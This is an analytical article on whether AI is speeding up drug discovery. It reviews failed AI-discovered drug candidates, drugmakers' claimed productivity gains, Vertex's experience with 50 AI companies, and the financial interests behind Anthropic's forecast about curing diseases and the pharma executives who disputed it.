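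The Phase 2 trial gave 62 patients one of two doses or a placebo for a year. REC-994 was safe, and early scans showed that the malformations had shrunk in about half of the patients on the higher dose, compared with 28% of those on placebo. Each group had about 20 patients, so the difference was only four or five people. When Recursion followed patients for longer, the benefit did not last, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025.

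*When Innovation Becomes Narrative* records that Recursion ended two other programmes at the same time. An interim check had suggested that REC-2282, for tumours caused by the inherited disease neurofibromatosis type 2, was unlikely to work. Recursion gave mainly commercial reasons for stopping REC-3964, which was meant to prevent repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The cuts followed Recursion's merger with Exscientia and were also meant to save money, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). A spokesperson called the cuts "data-driven" and a planned result of the merger.

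Only REC-3964 was a new molecule developed by Recursion. The other two drugs already existed, so they tested the company's ability to match a drug to a disease more than its ability to design one. The same is true of its most promising remaining candidate, REC-4881, which it licensed from Takeda. In a Phase 2 trial without a placebo group, REC-4881 reduced polyps in patients with an inherited bowel condition by 43% to 53%, according to IntuitionLabs. If REC-4881 succeeds, it will be good evidence for Recursion's image-reading method, but not for AI-designed molecules.

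A failure at BenevolentAI, the company that proposed baricitinib for COVID-19, shows the difference between the two phases more clearly. The company used AI to choose the targets for BEN-2293, an eczema ointment, and then developed a new molecule to block them. In a Phase 2a trial that reported in April 2023, patients tolerated the ointment well, but it reduced neither itching nor inflammation more than placebo did. The problem was apparently the choice of targets rather than the molecule. BenevolentAI cut about half its staff within weeks. Fortune reports that it left the Amsterdam stock exchange in March 2025, before merging with another company.

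A drug can also fail after a good Phase 2. Ulotaront, a schizophrenia drug from the Japanese company Sumitomo, came out of a system that used machine learning to analyse how compounds changed the behaviour of mice. It beat placebo in a Phase 2 trial of 245 patients, published in 2020, but failed both of its Phase 3 trials in 2023. Sumitomo blamed a high placebo response, according to MedCity News (2023). Patients on dummy pills improved so much that the drug could not do significantly better. That happens often in psychiatry, so the explanation is believable, but a drug with a large effect would probably have passed anyway. Ulotaront was one of the few AI-discovered candidates that had enough time to win approval by 2026.

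Development of two of Exscientia's three pioneering molecules has also ended. Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after Phase 1, although it appeared safe. Whether that trial counts as a success depends on whether success means appearing safe or advancing to Phase 2. Exscientia stopped developing EXS21546, for solid tumours, in 2023 because it doubted that any dose would be both effective and tolerable.

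These failures resemble those of conventional drugs. Most of the drugs were safe enough but didn't help patients sufficiently, and companies dropped a few for financial or strategic reasons. About nine in ten conventional candidates also fail, so these failures don't prove that AI doesn't work, but they are evidence against the idea that AI had already learned to avoid the usual mistakes.

### What an approval in 2027 would change

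If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, many news outlets will call it the first AI drug. For people who accept that label, the approval would end the simplest version of the critics' argument. It would also show that a molecule designed largely on computers can meet the agency's ordinary standards, though the Phase 3 results have already mostly shown this. Scientists would learn little from the approval, because the FDA approves roughly nine in ten of the drugs that reach this stage.

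A first approval would provide almost no evidence about whether AI has raised success rates. About 17 AI-discovered candidates had entered trials by the end of 2020, perhaps seven of them new molecules. At an ordinary 10% success rate, seven candidates have a 52% chance of producing at least one approval. If AI has doubled that rate to 20%, the chance is 79%. At least one approval is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if AI has doubled the success rate as if it has changed nothing.

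Approval of zasocitinib also wouldn't show that AI has made drug development faster in general. Nimbus identified the drug in 2020, so approval would come about seven years later, well under the 12-year average that Narasimhan gives. But zasocitinib had a known target and a disease in which drugs can be tested quickly, and an Alzheimer's drug would have neither advantage.

A rejection would be just as easy to overinterpret. The FDA can turn down a good drug because of a problem at a factory, and a rejection would not make zasocitinib's trial results any weaker.

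A much better test would be the Phase 2 success rate across many AI-discovered drugs. Reliably detecting a rise from 28% to 42%, enough to raise the overall success rate by half, would take about 85 completed trials. Failures would have to be reported as fully as successes. Ten such trials had been completed by the end of 2023. If the industry count is right and another 56 programmes are now in Phase 2, this test could give an answer around the end of the decade.

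## What drugmakers say AI does in their research

The companies whose leaders rejected Amodei's forecast use AI heavily. In April 2026 AstraZeneca was running about 1,000 AI pilot projects and had certified more than 17,000 employees in AI skills (Estrada, 2026, *How AstraZeneca’s 17,000 AI-certified employees are helping it reach a ‘stretch goal’*). In June its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, told CNBC's *Mad Money* that "the value of AI in our industry is productivity improvement" (quoted in Healthcare Digital, *AstraZeneca CEO*).

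Productivity here means the number of approved drugs a company gets for a given amount of time and money. A drugmaker could double it by bringing out twice as many drugs of the kind it already sells, most of which treat diseases without curing them. Soriot could therefore consistently praise AI in June and doubt in November that it would soon cure cancer.

### Measurements, claims and goals

Counts of pilot projects and certificates measure effort. AstraZeneca's finance chief, Aradhana Sarin, told Estrada that pilots create value only when the company makes them part of its everyday work. Figures for results are scarcer. Most of the results in the table come from Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI’s ‘measurable impact’*, which covers the companies' spring 2026 earnings announcements. Pfizer's figure and the one for choosing patients come from tests that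 researchers have presented publicly.

| Task | Company | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets and designing molecules | Bristol Myers Squibb | Half the time | Goal |
| Finding promising molecules | AstraZeneca | Half the time | Company's claim about past work |
| Generating molecules to fit a protein | Pfizer | Up to 70 times faster than earlier models | Measured computing time |
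| Choosing patients | AstraZeneca | 43% lower risk of cancer progression or death than on chemotherapy, in selected patients | Trial data, analysed afterwards |
| Running trials | Bristol Myers Squibb | 30% less time than a few years ago | Expectation |
| Working out how to manufacture a drug | AstraZeneca | Half the time | Goal |

### Choosing targets

AstraZeneca added its first AI-generated target to its portfolio in January 2021, which Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca scores new goal on the pipeline front* called a milestone. The target was for chronic kidney disease and came from BenevolentAI, which had proposed baricitinib for COVID-19 a year earlier. BenevolentAI's software used published papers and genetic and chemical data to rank proteins, which AstraZeneca's scientists then checked in the laboratory. If work before human trials takes four years, as it does on average at Novartis, a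 drug against this target would have entered trials around 2025, so it is too early to know whether the target was a good choice.

Bristol Myers Squibb's goal is only about speed, and a wrong target chosen in half the time will still fail in Phase 2.

GSK also starts with a medicine and uses AI to look for other diseases it might treat. Its chief executive, Luke Miels, told journalists, without giving figures, that this helps GSK decide which companies or drugs to buy, because the seller may not have noticed every use.

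### Designing molecules

AstraZeneca's main tool for designing molecules is Reinvent, a generative model that anyone can download. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of letters and symbols, and Reinvent learns from a large collection of these lines which character tends to follow which. After this training, it can write realistic molecules, but they aren't designed for any particular purpose.

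The chemists then define a score, *S*, between 0 and 1. It might combine how tightly another program expects the molecule to attach to the target, how well it should dissolve and how easy it should be to make. A second copy of the model trains until the probability that it writes a molecule *m* comes close to this:

log *P*new(*m*) = log *P*original(*m*) + σ × *S*(*m*)

The number σ sets how much the score matters. A molecule that scores zero gets no boost, while one with a high score becomes far more likely. After many rounds, the model mostly writes molecules that look realistic and score well.

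The method can only be as good as the score. Chemists can write a decent score for solubility, but nobody can write one for whether a molecule will help people with Alzheimer's. Shaywitz lists three conditions under which AI tends to do well: enough relevant data, a sufficiently precise goal, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Designing molecules comes much closer to meeting these conditions than choosing a target does.

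Soriot said Reinvent was "fundamentally changing the speed" at which the company gets from a concept to a lead. A lead is a promising molecule that chemists still have to improve before it becomes a drug candidate, so the halving in the table covers only part of the discovery stage. If finding a lead used to take a year, AstraZeneca now saves six months of a process that lasts about 12 years. The larger benefit may be that the same chemists can work on more projects.

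Pfizer's model, FLOWR, designs molecules in three dimensions to fit a pocket on a protein. It starts with a random cloud of atoms inside the pocket, then shifts and relabels them in small steps until they form a molecule that fits. Pfizer's researchers developed it with colleagues at AstraZeneca. The 70-fold gain is relative to earlier models of the same type and applies only to the time a computer needs to produce a design. Making and testing a molecule still takes weeks. In its Huntington's project, Novartis made only one in every 250,000 of the compounds its AI designed, so the laboratory was already much slower than the computer.

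Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said in August that AI was "the structural transformation opportunity" for speeding up the company's research and that he wanted an "AI-native R&D organization", BioSpace reports. Chris Boshoff, the chief scientific officer, was more cautious in December, although he said that Pfizer uses AI "for everything", according to Newsroom America. He didn't say how much AI has contributed so far to his goal of doubling late-stage successes. Bourla has also put limits on AI's role. AskFuzz, a site that summarises news, quotes him as saying that AI can design a medicine "once we know the target", which excludes the harder problem of finding the target.

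### Predicting toxicity

Soriot said in June that AI helps AstraZeneca remove likely side effects from a molecule while designing it. He gave no figure, and no other large drugmaker seems to have published one. AI models for this task use a molecule's structure to predict specific kinds of harm, such as blocking hERG, a channel in heart cells. Drugs that block it can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and companies have tested thousands of compounds for this effect, so there is plenty of data to train a model on.

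Eli Lilly has gone furthest in sharing models of this kind. In September 2025 it launched TuneLab, which gives small biotechnology companies access to models trained on its own records of how hundreds of thousands of molecules behaved in safety and absorption tests. In return, each company helps improve the models by training a copy on its own computers and sending back the changes to the model, so its data stay private. Lilly's records of failed compounds are especially useful because journals mostly publish successes.

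TuneLab fits the case for narrow models that David Ricks, Lilly's chief executive, made in March. He argued that biology, unlike a language, doesn't follow the same rules everywhere. "We're sort of like a toddler in the language of biology", Angelo quotes him as saying. But Shaywitz points out that pooled data may be less consistent than they appear, because two laboratories can run what looks like the same experiment on the same type of cell and get different answers.

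Lilly's response is to produce more data under its own control. In January it announced a joint laboratory with the chipmaker Nvidia, and the two companies will invest up to $1 billion over five years in AI drug discovery and robotics, according to 金融界. They plan to have robots run experiments around the clock and models learn from the results and propose the next experiments. This could fill in some of Ricks's "largely blank" map, mostly the parts scientists can study in a dish. The laboratory is less than a year old and has no results that bear on the dispute.

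### Planning trials and finding patients

AstraZeneca's best evidence comes from a system it calls quantitative continuous scoring. The software uses digital images of a patient's tumour to measure how much of a protein is on the surface of each cell and how much is inside. It then classifies the patient as likely or unlikely to respond to the cancer drug Datroway, an antibody that carries chemotherapy into cells that have that protein.

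Researchers applied the software to tumour samples from a finished lung cancer trial. Among patients it classed as likely to respond, those on Datroway had a 43% lower risk of cancer progression or death than those on ordinary chemotherapy. Among the other patients, Datroway did no better than chemotherapy. Analyses done after a trial ends often show better results than later trials do, so AstraZeneca is now using the system in a Phase 3 trial.

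If that trial confirms the result, AI will have helped with the part of development where most of the money is lost. Suppose a drug has an effect of 0.4 in half of patients and none in the rest. Its average effect is 0.2, and a trial needs about 525 patients per group to detect it. If software could identify the patients who respond, the trial would need only about 131 per group, though the company would have to screen twice as many people as it enrolled. The drug would then be approved only for the patients it helps. Amodei's argument about strong drugs and small trials would thus apply to a drug that already exists.

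AstraZeneca also works with Tempus, an American company that collects data on cancer patients. Soriot said the two companies had built an AI agent that combines clinical and laboratory data to estimate a Phase 3 trial's probability of success. AstraZeneca spends $300 million to $500 million on such a trial, so he called the possible productivity gain "enormous". He didn't say how often the agent is right.

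Suppose a company has 20 drugs ready for Phase 3, each trial costs $400 million, and 11 of the drugs would pass, in line with Norstella's 55%. Testing all 20 would cost $8 billion, or about $727 million per success. If the company drops four drugs on the agent's advice, and three of those would have failed, it spends $6.4 billion on ten successes, or $640 million each. The cost per success falls by 12%, but patients get one fewer drug. The number of new drugs rises only if the company spends the savings on other good candidates.

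Drugmakers have given fewer figures for the everyday work of planning trials. *AstraZeneca Scaling Up Use of Generative AI to Help Reach 2030 Ambitions* (Borfitz, 2025) describes a tool for drafting trial protocols, which the company built with its medical writers, and an assistant that locates features on CT scans in three dimensions. IMD, a Swiss business school, says AstraZeneca also uses AI to choose doses and to find cancer drugs that work well together. Bristol Myers Squibb's expected saving of 30% depends partly on a deal it signed in March with Faro, which sells AI software for designing and drafting trials, so most of the saving had yet to happen when the company gave the figure.

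### Writing documents

Vertex gives the most modest account of AI's help with paperwork. A trial may run at 200 hospitals, each with its own set of forms based on the protocol. According to BioCentury's *Beating the odds by sticking to the serial strategy*, David Altshuler, the company's chief scientific officer, said that AI now does much of the filling in that people used to do, though people still check the forms. The work is "not going from eight hours to five minutes", he said.

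That is a much smaller reduction than the "months to minutes" in Anthropic's letter to investors. Both could be accurate if Anthropic counts the time needed to produce a draft and Altshuler counts the time until someone can sign it, which is the only one of the two that matters to a patient waiting for a drug.

AstraZeneca hopes an AI agent will halve the work of finding a reliable way to manufacture a drug and documenting it for regulators. Drugmakers do much of this work while trials are under way, so finishing it early wouldn't necessarily bring the drug to market sooner.

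### Where productivity has improved

Shaywitz and his co-authors say AI is visible everywhere in drug development except in the productivity statistics, as the economist Robert Solow joked about computers in 1987. IQVIA (2026) supports this view. It found that a small group of young companies' drug programmes with verified use of AI succeeded in Phase 2 about as often as programmes without it. Too few had reached Phase 3 for a comparison. Across the industry, success rates were unchanged from the year before.

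AstraZeneca has improved a great deal, but most of the improvement came before today's AI. Its scientists reported in 2018 that the share of its drug candidates that made it through Phase 3 had risen from 4% in 2005–10 to 19% in 2012–16. They credited running fewer projects and assessing each one more strictly on its target, tissue, safety, choice of patients and market. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *AstraZeneca’s CEO on competing in the new world order*, writes that the company's success in taking drugs to late development is still far above the industry average.

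This makes AI's contribution hard to isolate. Estrada reports that AstraZeneca plans to launch 20 new medicines by 2030 and had launched nine by April. Trials take so long that most of the 20 must have been well into development before the company had decent generative AI tools. If AstraZeneca meets the target, the older reforms will deserve much of the credit.

### Vertex and the 50 AI companies

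Jeff Leiden's evidence from Vertex concerns a different use of AI, in which outside companies try to develop a drug from a drugmaker's data. Roughly 50 AI companies went through data on some 10,000 Vertex compounds without developing an effective drug, and Leiden concludes from this that AI doesn't work on its own.

Reports of his remarks leave out most of the details needed to interpret this apparently large experiment, including its dates. If most of the work took place before 2021, the companies had neither AlphaFold's library of structures nor modern language models, and the result is weak evidence about the tools of 2026. It is also unclear whether all 50 received the full data set, how long they had, and whether Vertex made and tested the molecules they proposed.

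The meaning of "an effective drug" matters even more. Vertex probably judged the proposals at an early stage, where different companies' standards vary widely. It almost certainly didn't take 50 projects far enough to learn whether they would win approval, since it had run only about 20 programmes in the two decades before Leiden joined. If "effective" did mean approved, the AI companies did badly. About 68% of discovery projects reach human trials and roughly 10% of candidates in trials win approval, so an ordinary project has about a 7% chance. Fifty independent projects would then produce three or four approved drugs on average, with only a 3% chance of producing none.

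The 50 attempts weren't independent either, because they all started from the same compounds. Vertex's chemists had presumably already picked out the best ones. If no good compounds were left, all 50 companies would fail.

Nobody has reported how many effective drugs Vertex's own scientists got from the same 10,000 compounds in the same time. The AI companies' result is damning if those scientists got three, but if they got none, it mainly shows that drugs are hard to find.

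Even so, the test is useful evidence against a common sales pitch from AI companies, that a drugmaker could hand over its data and get a drug back. All 50 companies had a strong commercial reason to succeed, since one success would have made a company's reputation. Leiden has good reason to distrust the next company that promises this, though his experience can't show what better systems will do.

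According to Altshuler, Vertex knows the proteins in its cystic fibrosis and pain programmes well, and has records of how changes in the structure of thousands of molecules altered their effect. Its scientists use AI to learn from those records and design new molecules, which is close to what the outside companies tried to do. He called AI "a game changer", but said it wouldn't help much without people who have the right laboratory tests and know where to apply it.

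### Leiden's explanation for Vertex's success

On 22 November, about two weeks after Leiden's remarks on AI appeared, Fortune published his essay. *Vertex's executive chairman* (Leiden, 2026) explains how his company beats the industry's odds. When he joined Vertex in 2009, its 20 programmes had produced one breakthrough product, the hepatitis C drug telaprevir. Two and a half years after telaprevir's launch, sofosbuvir, a better drug from another company, made it obsolete.

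Vertex then looked at why drugs fail. Leiden writes that the scientists had usually made a molecule that hit its target, but "they had chosen the wrong target in the first place". The company therefore limited itself to diseases with targets that human genetics or existing drugs had already validated. It gave up promising discoveries and acquisitions that fell outside this "sandbox".

His explanation of why drugs fail weakens his own test. The AI companies worked with data on compounds, so they were trying to make better molecules. If molecules are seldom the reason drugs fail, even complete success by those companies would not have addressed the main problem. Their failure also doesn't show whether AI could help Vertex choose targets.

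The essay's headline puts Vertex's "drug-trial success rate" at over 70%, against 10% to 20% for the industry. If 70% of Vertex's drugs passed each of the three trial phases, about 34% would pass all three. But the comparison with 10% to 20% suggests that the figure covers the whole path from first trial to approval, which would be extraordinary. Based on Minikel and colleagues' results, choosing targets with support from human genetics would explain a rate of only about 23%.

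Vertex's repeated work on one disease probably explains some of the rest. BioCentury reports that Vertex has launched eight drugs since 2011. Five of them treat cystic fibrosis by acting on the same faulty protein, so each new one started with most of the biology settled. The strategy is sensible, but the five drugs reflect something closer to one good choice of target than five. Even a validated target doesn't guarantee success. In 2020 and 2021, Vertex dropped two drugs for alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited disease whose genetic cause is well known. It dropped one because of possible liver damage and the other because its effect was too small.

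Even if heavily discounted, Vertex's record supports the executives' view that choosing the right problem matters more than making molecules quickly. But there is a limit to how far others can copy its method, because Vertex succeeds partly by avoiding diseases without a validated target. These include most cases of Alzheimer's and depression, which Amodei expects to disappear.

### A tool or a source of drugs

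The drug executives' enthusiasm and scepticism are consistent if they are talking about two different uses of AI. One is as a tool that speeds up particular tasks for scientists, who choose the target, run the tests and decide what to do next. The other is as an independent source of drugs that would do most of that work itself. Altshuler made the clearest case for AI as a tool, saying that developing a drug means getting "500 things" right and that AI can help with several of them but not with others. Speeding up one of them won't bring the drug any sooner if another is holding it up.

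Insilico, the independent drug developer behind rentosertib, relies on AI from the start. It told PharmaVoice that it had not found the drug "by starting from a conventional target and simply screening more compounds". But Insilico also employs chemists and biologists and pays hospitals to run its trials. It is a drug company with unusually good tools, and rentosertib has yet to pass Phase 3.

AI agents weaken this distinction further because they can carry out a series of tasks that used to need a specialist at every step. In Anthropic's protein-design experiment, Claude worked without scientific guidance after the first prompt, so the agent supplied part of the expertise that Altshuler said must come from the company. Leiden's statement that AI doesn't work on its own is no longer true of molecule design, at least for small proteins.

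People still chose the targets, and outside laboratories made and tested the proteins. Using outside laboratories is a poor reason to deny that an AI works independently, since many small drug companies also hire others to do their experiments. The human choice of targets is a better reason, because Leiden thinks most drugs fail at that step, and no agent has yet picked a new target for a common disease that went on to help patients in a large trial.

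The AI companies are also becoming drug developers. Anthropic bought a biotechnology company early in 2026 and later bought a second, which had one employee and relied almost entirely on AI. In October OpenAI announced that it was buying an AI drug-discovery company. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, counts the AI companies' arrival among the year's main developments, but still thinks AI will not cure most diseases within ten years. A one-person company can design molecules with AI agents, but to sell a medicine it needs either a large drugmaker as a partner or its own factories, regulatory staff and a sales force that can number several thousand, as Newsroom America notes.

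A fairer version of Vertex's test is now possible. A drugmaker could give its own chemists and a group of AI agents the same data, budget and laboratory time, and define success in advance as a candidate good enough for human trials. It could also give both teams a disease without a validated target, to test the most important step. Discovery takes two to four years, so the first comparison would produce a result by about 2030. The second would not produce one until the drugs had finished Phase 2.

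## Whose interests lie behind the predictions and the doubts

Nobody had run such a test by December 2026, so both sides were still asking the public to trust them, and both had money at stake. Their companies also buy from each other and develop drugs together, and the chief executive of Novartis sits on Anthropic's board. News coverage mostly described the dispute as technology against pharma, which fits the people who spoke but not the ties between their companies.

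### What Anthropic stood to gain

Amodei predicted the end of four diseases in a video made to sell shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes two groups of sellers. The company was issuing new shares to raise money, and some earlier shareholders were selling theirs and keeping the proceeds, so both would gain from a higher price.

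Investors had few figures for judging Anthropic's drug business. 刘 (2026) reports in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* that the company's filing names life sciences as an important market, but that Anthropic hasn't disclosed what it earns or spends there. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* that several investors said a key question was how far AI companies could expand into new markets. A forecast that AI will end cancer suggests that one of those markets is very large.

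The share sale can't fully explain the forecast, because Amodei published much the same one two years earlier. He trained as a biophysicist, and has said that his father died of an illness that became far more treatable within a few years. But Anthropic was already raising money from private investors in 2024, so the early date doesn't rule out a financial motive. The clearest change was in the wording, which was firmest in the investor video and more cautious before and after it, so the sale may explain the stronger wording better than it explains the belief.

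A failed forecast would also hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors. But nobody can be certain the forecast has failed until 2036, long after the first investors bought their shares. American law protects listed companies from some lawsuits over mistaken forecasts, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Amodei's "I think" may still help, because courts treat a sincere opinion more leniently than a statement of fact.

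### What drugmakers stood to gain

A drugmaker's share price depends heavily on the sales investors expect it to make years from now. AstraZeneca earns more than 40% of its revenue from cancer drugs, and Eli Lilly sells a drug for Alzheimer's. If investors believed both diseases would be gone by 2036, they would pay less for shares in either company today.

Returns on drug research are already low. 刘 cites a Deloitte study of 20 large drugmakers, which put the average cost of bringing a drug to market at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. The companies could expect a return of 7% a year on their late-stage drugs. Without the new weight-loss and diabetes drugs, the expected return was only 2.9%, less than US government bonds paid that year.

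Drugmakers defend high prices to governments by pointing to the cost and risk of research. If AI made research cheap and reliable, health systems would have a much better argument for paying less.

The executives' insistence on human trials is harder to interpret. Shorter trials would save their companies money, so in one way they were arguing against their own interest. But expensive trials keep out competitors, since few start-ups can pay for a large Phase 3 trial.

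Drugmakers want investors to think they use AI well, so they don't benefit from dismissing it altogether. They benefit most from the view that AI is valuable to an experienced drug company and useless without one, which is close to what Leiden said. In *Why big pharma is teaming up with AI giants*, Kell (2025) reports that Lilly's chief AI officer, Thomas Fuchs, made a similar argument a year before the dispute. Fuchs expected the greatest advances to come from combining Lilly's own data, computers and scientists.

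Some investors already see it that way. On 27 November, Waight (2026) wrote in *Cash in as drug companies get an AI boost* that AI might bring drug companies big breakthroughs, and asked which companies would benefit.

### Ties between the two industries

金融界 reported in early November that Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi each work with OpenAI or Anthropic. Better sources support this claim for all three companies. 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* uses Anthropic's announcement to describe the work with Bristol Myers Squibb. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* names Sanofi and Novo Nordisk as users of Claude.

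| Drugmaker | Ties to AI companies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novartis | Its chief executive is on Anthropic's board; works with Isomorphic Labs | קאהאן; Fortune |
| Eli Lilly | Works with Isomorphic Labs; deal worth up to $2.75 billion with Insilico; joint laboratory with Nvidia | Fortune; BioSpace; 金融界 |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Uses Claude to assess plans for early trials | 龙 |
| Novo Nordisk | Works with both OpenAI and Anthropic | Mills; BioSpace |
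| Sanofi, AbbVie | Use Claude | BioSpace |
| Moderna | Works with OpenAI | Mills |

According to 刘, Anthropic also says in its filing that nine of the world's ten largest drugmakers are customers, and that each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. AstraZeneca, Novartis and Lilly, whose chief executives objected to Anthropic's forecast in November, all rank in the top ten, so at least two of them were paying Anthropic. The minimum payment is tiny for companies that spend billions on research, so it gives them little reason to flatter Anthropic or attack it.

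Narasimhan's interests conflict the most. As Novartis's chief executive, he gains if investors think drugmakers are hard to replace. As a director of Anthropic, he has a duty to that company, yet he publicly disagreed with its chief executive's timetable four days after its shares began trading. His position is hard to predict from his interests, so his arguments are more useful than most.

His figures may still have varied with his audience, since he gave the higher of his two success-rate forecasts at Anthropic's own launch event. But that forecast had no deadline, which could also explain the difference.

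### AI companies that now develop drugs

Anthropic has become a small drug developer as well as a supplier. It bought Coefficient Bio in April for about $400 million. In June it announced programmes for neglected diseases that the drug industry considers unprofitable, The Decoder reports. It also hired John Jumper, one of the scientists behind AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind.

Anthropic made its second purchase, Mithril Medicine, in July and announced it on 27 October, the day after filing to sell shares. The company had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger. According to 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), he used Claude to manage contracts, shipments and experiments at 11 outside laboratories, and also had part-time advisers and money from the investment firm Atlas Venture.

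Mithril's two projects are now among Anthropic's first drug programmes. Both are for rare inherited muscle diseases in which muscle cells lose their attachment to the tissue around them. The treatment is an antibody that holds the cell at one end and the surrounding tissue at the other.

Tranbarger took one project from idea to first mouse experiment in under 18 months. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died, compared with one on the highest dose. If the high-dose group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the drug's favour about one time in seven, so the survival result is only weak evidence.

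Anthropic expects to be ready for a first human trial no earlier than the end of 2028. If trials and review then took the usual seven to ten years, approval would come between late 2035 and late 2038. Anthropic's first drug might arrive only after the date by which Amodei expects cancer and Alzheimer's to be gone. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the project is small and Anthropic runs it partly to learn how to build better tools. Rare-disease trials can also be short. Still, the company's plan for its own drug looks much closer to the drugmakers' timetable than to the one in the video.

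Anthropic also announced work with six partners. One of them, the drug company Enveda, tested Claude on 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven more, and the time people spent on the review fell from over 25 hours to under three. 刘 notes that results like these come mostly from companies' joint research with Anthropic and don't show that AI raises the success rate in human trials.

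A company that sells tools to drugmakers while developing its own drugs has a conflict of interest. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that drugmakers may worry about a technology company moving into their business. Neglected diseases are a sensible place for Anthropic to start, because its customers have little interest in them.

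OpenAI has moved less far into the drug business. In October it bought Orchestra Bio, which 金融界 describes as a drug-discovery company but OpenAI presents as a platform for coordinating drug development. The platform's AI agents monitor studies, track schedules and look for likely delays. In Narasimhan's terms, this reduces operational delay but not biological delay. OpenAI is selling a service to drugmakers and would profit from it even if none of their drugs cured a disease.

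Isomorphic Labs has the most money. Jensen (2026) reports in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that it raised $5 billion on 17 November, a week after Amodei's video. The investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also took part. Isomorphic had already raised $2.1 billion in May, and Jensen calls the two rounds the largest in biotechnology this year. Together they total $7.1 billion, close to the $8.4 billion that McKinsey says private investors put into all AI drug discovery in 2025.

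Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Isomorphic has not yet begun a human trial. At Deloitte's average cost per drug, $7.1 billion would pay for fewer than three approved drugs. Isomorphic hopes to spend less than that per drug, but $7.1 billion is still small for the goal Hassabis talks about, ending all disease.

Large investments show that people risking their own money take the technology seriously. They are weaker evidence that the drugs will work, because an early investor can profit once later investors pay a higher price. Reid (2026), in *Only a Constellation of Stars*, argues that Isomorphic raised the earlier $2.1 billion partly because Hassabis promised to "solve all disease". He traces 55 years of such promises from respected institutions and writes that none came true, though most led to real but mundane progress.

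### Scientists with less at stake

Eric Topol's objection deserves more weight than most because it goes against his own interests. He has written a popular book on AI in medicine and has advised health-technology companies, so he would gain from greater public enthusiasm, yet he called the ten-year goal impossible. He gave no argument in his post, so it adds an informed and fairly independent opinion but no new evidence.

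Rod Wong, a doctor who runs a biotechnology investment fund, is a similar case. In a reply that Marcus reprinted, he called himself an "AI bull" and expected timelines to get a lot shorter. But he said drug development has steps nobody is allowed to skip, including mouse experiments, manufacturing and meetings with the FDA.

Replies like these can't show what scientists in general think. Marcus chose them, and he had just published an essay explaining why he wouldn't buy Anthropic's shares. People who think a claim is absurd are also more likely to reply than people who find it plausible.

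Some biologists side with the optimists. Derya Unutmaz, a professor of immunology, predicted in a podcast that medicine could address most diseases within 10 to 15 years, according to Cryptonewz's *AI in Healthcare?*. He has a tie to OpenAI, which in 2024 gave him and a small group of other medical researchers free subscriptions to its most expensive ChatGPT plan. That benefit is minor compared with a stake in a company selling shares.

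His forecast is also more cautious than Amodei's. It starts at ten years, where Amodei's ends, and addressing a disease, as he predicts, could mean only controlling it. So although he is a biologist who is very hopeful about AI, he is closer to Narasimhan on timing than a description of the dispute as technology against pharma would suggest.

Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing who appeared on the same podcast, gave a roughly 50% chance that medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity" by the late 2030s. At that point, each year of research would add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy. He leads a foundation that depends on donations for this kind of research, so he too has a reason to be hopeful in public.

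### Why an interest doesn't refute a claim

People with an interest in a claim may make it whether or not it is true. The claim then tells a listener very little, but it doesn't become less likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the claim if it is true ÷ chance of hearing it if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives Amodei's forecast a 10% chance of being true, and thinks a chief executive selling shares would make such a forecast 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing the forecast should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11%, but it would be a mistake to lower the estimate because Amodei was selling shares.

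An objection from someone who would prefer the forecast to be true can change the estimate more. If Topol would call the goal impossible 60% of the time when it was impossible and 20% of the time when it was possible, his post should lower the reader's estimate from 10% to about 4%. These percentages are invented, but other reasonable choices would also lower the estimate.

A person's motive for making a claim is weak evidence of whether it is true. In November 2020, Pfizer announced that early results showed its COVID-19 vaccine was more than 90% effective. The company's share price jumped, and its chief executive, Albert Bourla, sold $5.6 million of shares the same day under a plan he had set up earlier. Although he had an enormous interest in the claim, the full trial confirmed it.

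Several people whose posts Marcus collected instead compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, who was convicted by a jury in 2022 of defrauding investors. One journalist asked how the two cases differ. Holmes misled investors about what her company's machines could already do, while Amodei was making a forecast about the 2030s. His forecast may be reckless, but it isn't fraud if he believes it.

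Interests matter most where outsiders can't check the evidence. Anyone can look up how long trials take and how many drugs fail, so it doesn't matter that drugmakers like to mention those facts. Leiden's account of the 50 AI companies calls for more caution, because only Vertex and those companies know what happened. The same caution applies when Anthropic and its partners measure how much time Claude has saved them.

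### How the coverage framed the dispute

Shrivastav gives the plainest version of the two-sided story, under a headline about Big Tech's promise meeting "Pharma Scepticism". The article quotes the investor video from the day before but doesn't mention the share sale or any partnership between the two industries. Its readers would naturally take Amodei for an outside enthusiast and the drug executives for neutral experts.

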